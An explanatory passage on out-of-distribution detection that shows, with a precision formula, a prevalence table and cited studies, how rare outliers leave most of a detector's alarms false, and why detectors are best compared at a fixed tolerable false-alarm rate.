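Outliers make up a far larger share of most benchmarks than of the inputs a deployed system is likely to receive. Suppose a detector catches 95% of outliers and wrongly flags 9.5% of ID inputs, the average FPR95 that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 after outlier exposure. If 1 input in 1,000 is an outlier, then 100,000 inputs include 100 outliers, of which the detector catches 95. It also wrongly flags about 9,490 of the 99,900 ID inputs, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

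The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of inputs that are outliers, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR is the share of outliers caught and FPR is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. The same detector gives very different results as π changes:

| Share of outliers | True alarms per 100,000 inputs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
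| 50% | 47,500 | 4,750 | 91% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 8,550 | 53% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,405 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 9,490 | 1% |

Without exposure, the FPR95 was 34.9%, which would mean about 34,900 false alarms and a precision of 0.3%. Exposure therefore removes almost three quarters of the false alarms, but 99 of every 100 remaining alarms are still false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

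*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) found the same effect in real data. One detector had a precision of 100% and 91% in two collections where all or most items were true cases. In another collection, where only 10.5% were true cases, its precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7%, while averaging the first two figures would have predicted about 95%.

Low prevalence can also reverse a choice between detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated pictures with an ensemble. If 1% of pictures are generated, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble raises 9.4 times as many false alarms. The paper's figures imply that the ensemble catches only about 6% more of the generated pictures.

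When outliers are rare, small errors in the false-alarm rate matter too. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold gives each known class a different false-alarm rate, so the overall rate changes with the mix of classes. In the example with 100,000 inputs, a rise of one percentage point adds about 1,000 false alarms, ten times the number of outliers.

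The classifier's errors on ID data may also outnumber the outliers. If the classifier is 95% accurate on ID data, it mislabels about 5,000 of the 99,900 ID inputs. A perfect OOD detector would prevent only the 100 wrong labels on outliers and would not correct those 5,000.

Developers should decide how many false alarms they can handle and compare detectors at that rate. If a hospital can review 100 false alarms per 100,000 scans, each detector's threshold should be set to flag about 0.1% of ID scans, and the detectors should be compared by the share of outliers they catch. AUROC and FPR95 may rank the detectors differently, because neither is measured at that false-alarm rate. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 0.1% also takes many more held-out ID examples than estimating one of 5%, since 1,000 examples would produce only about one false alarm.
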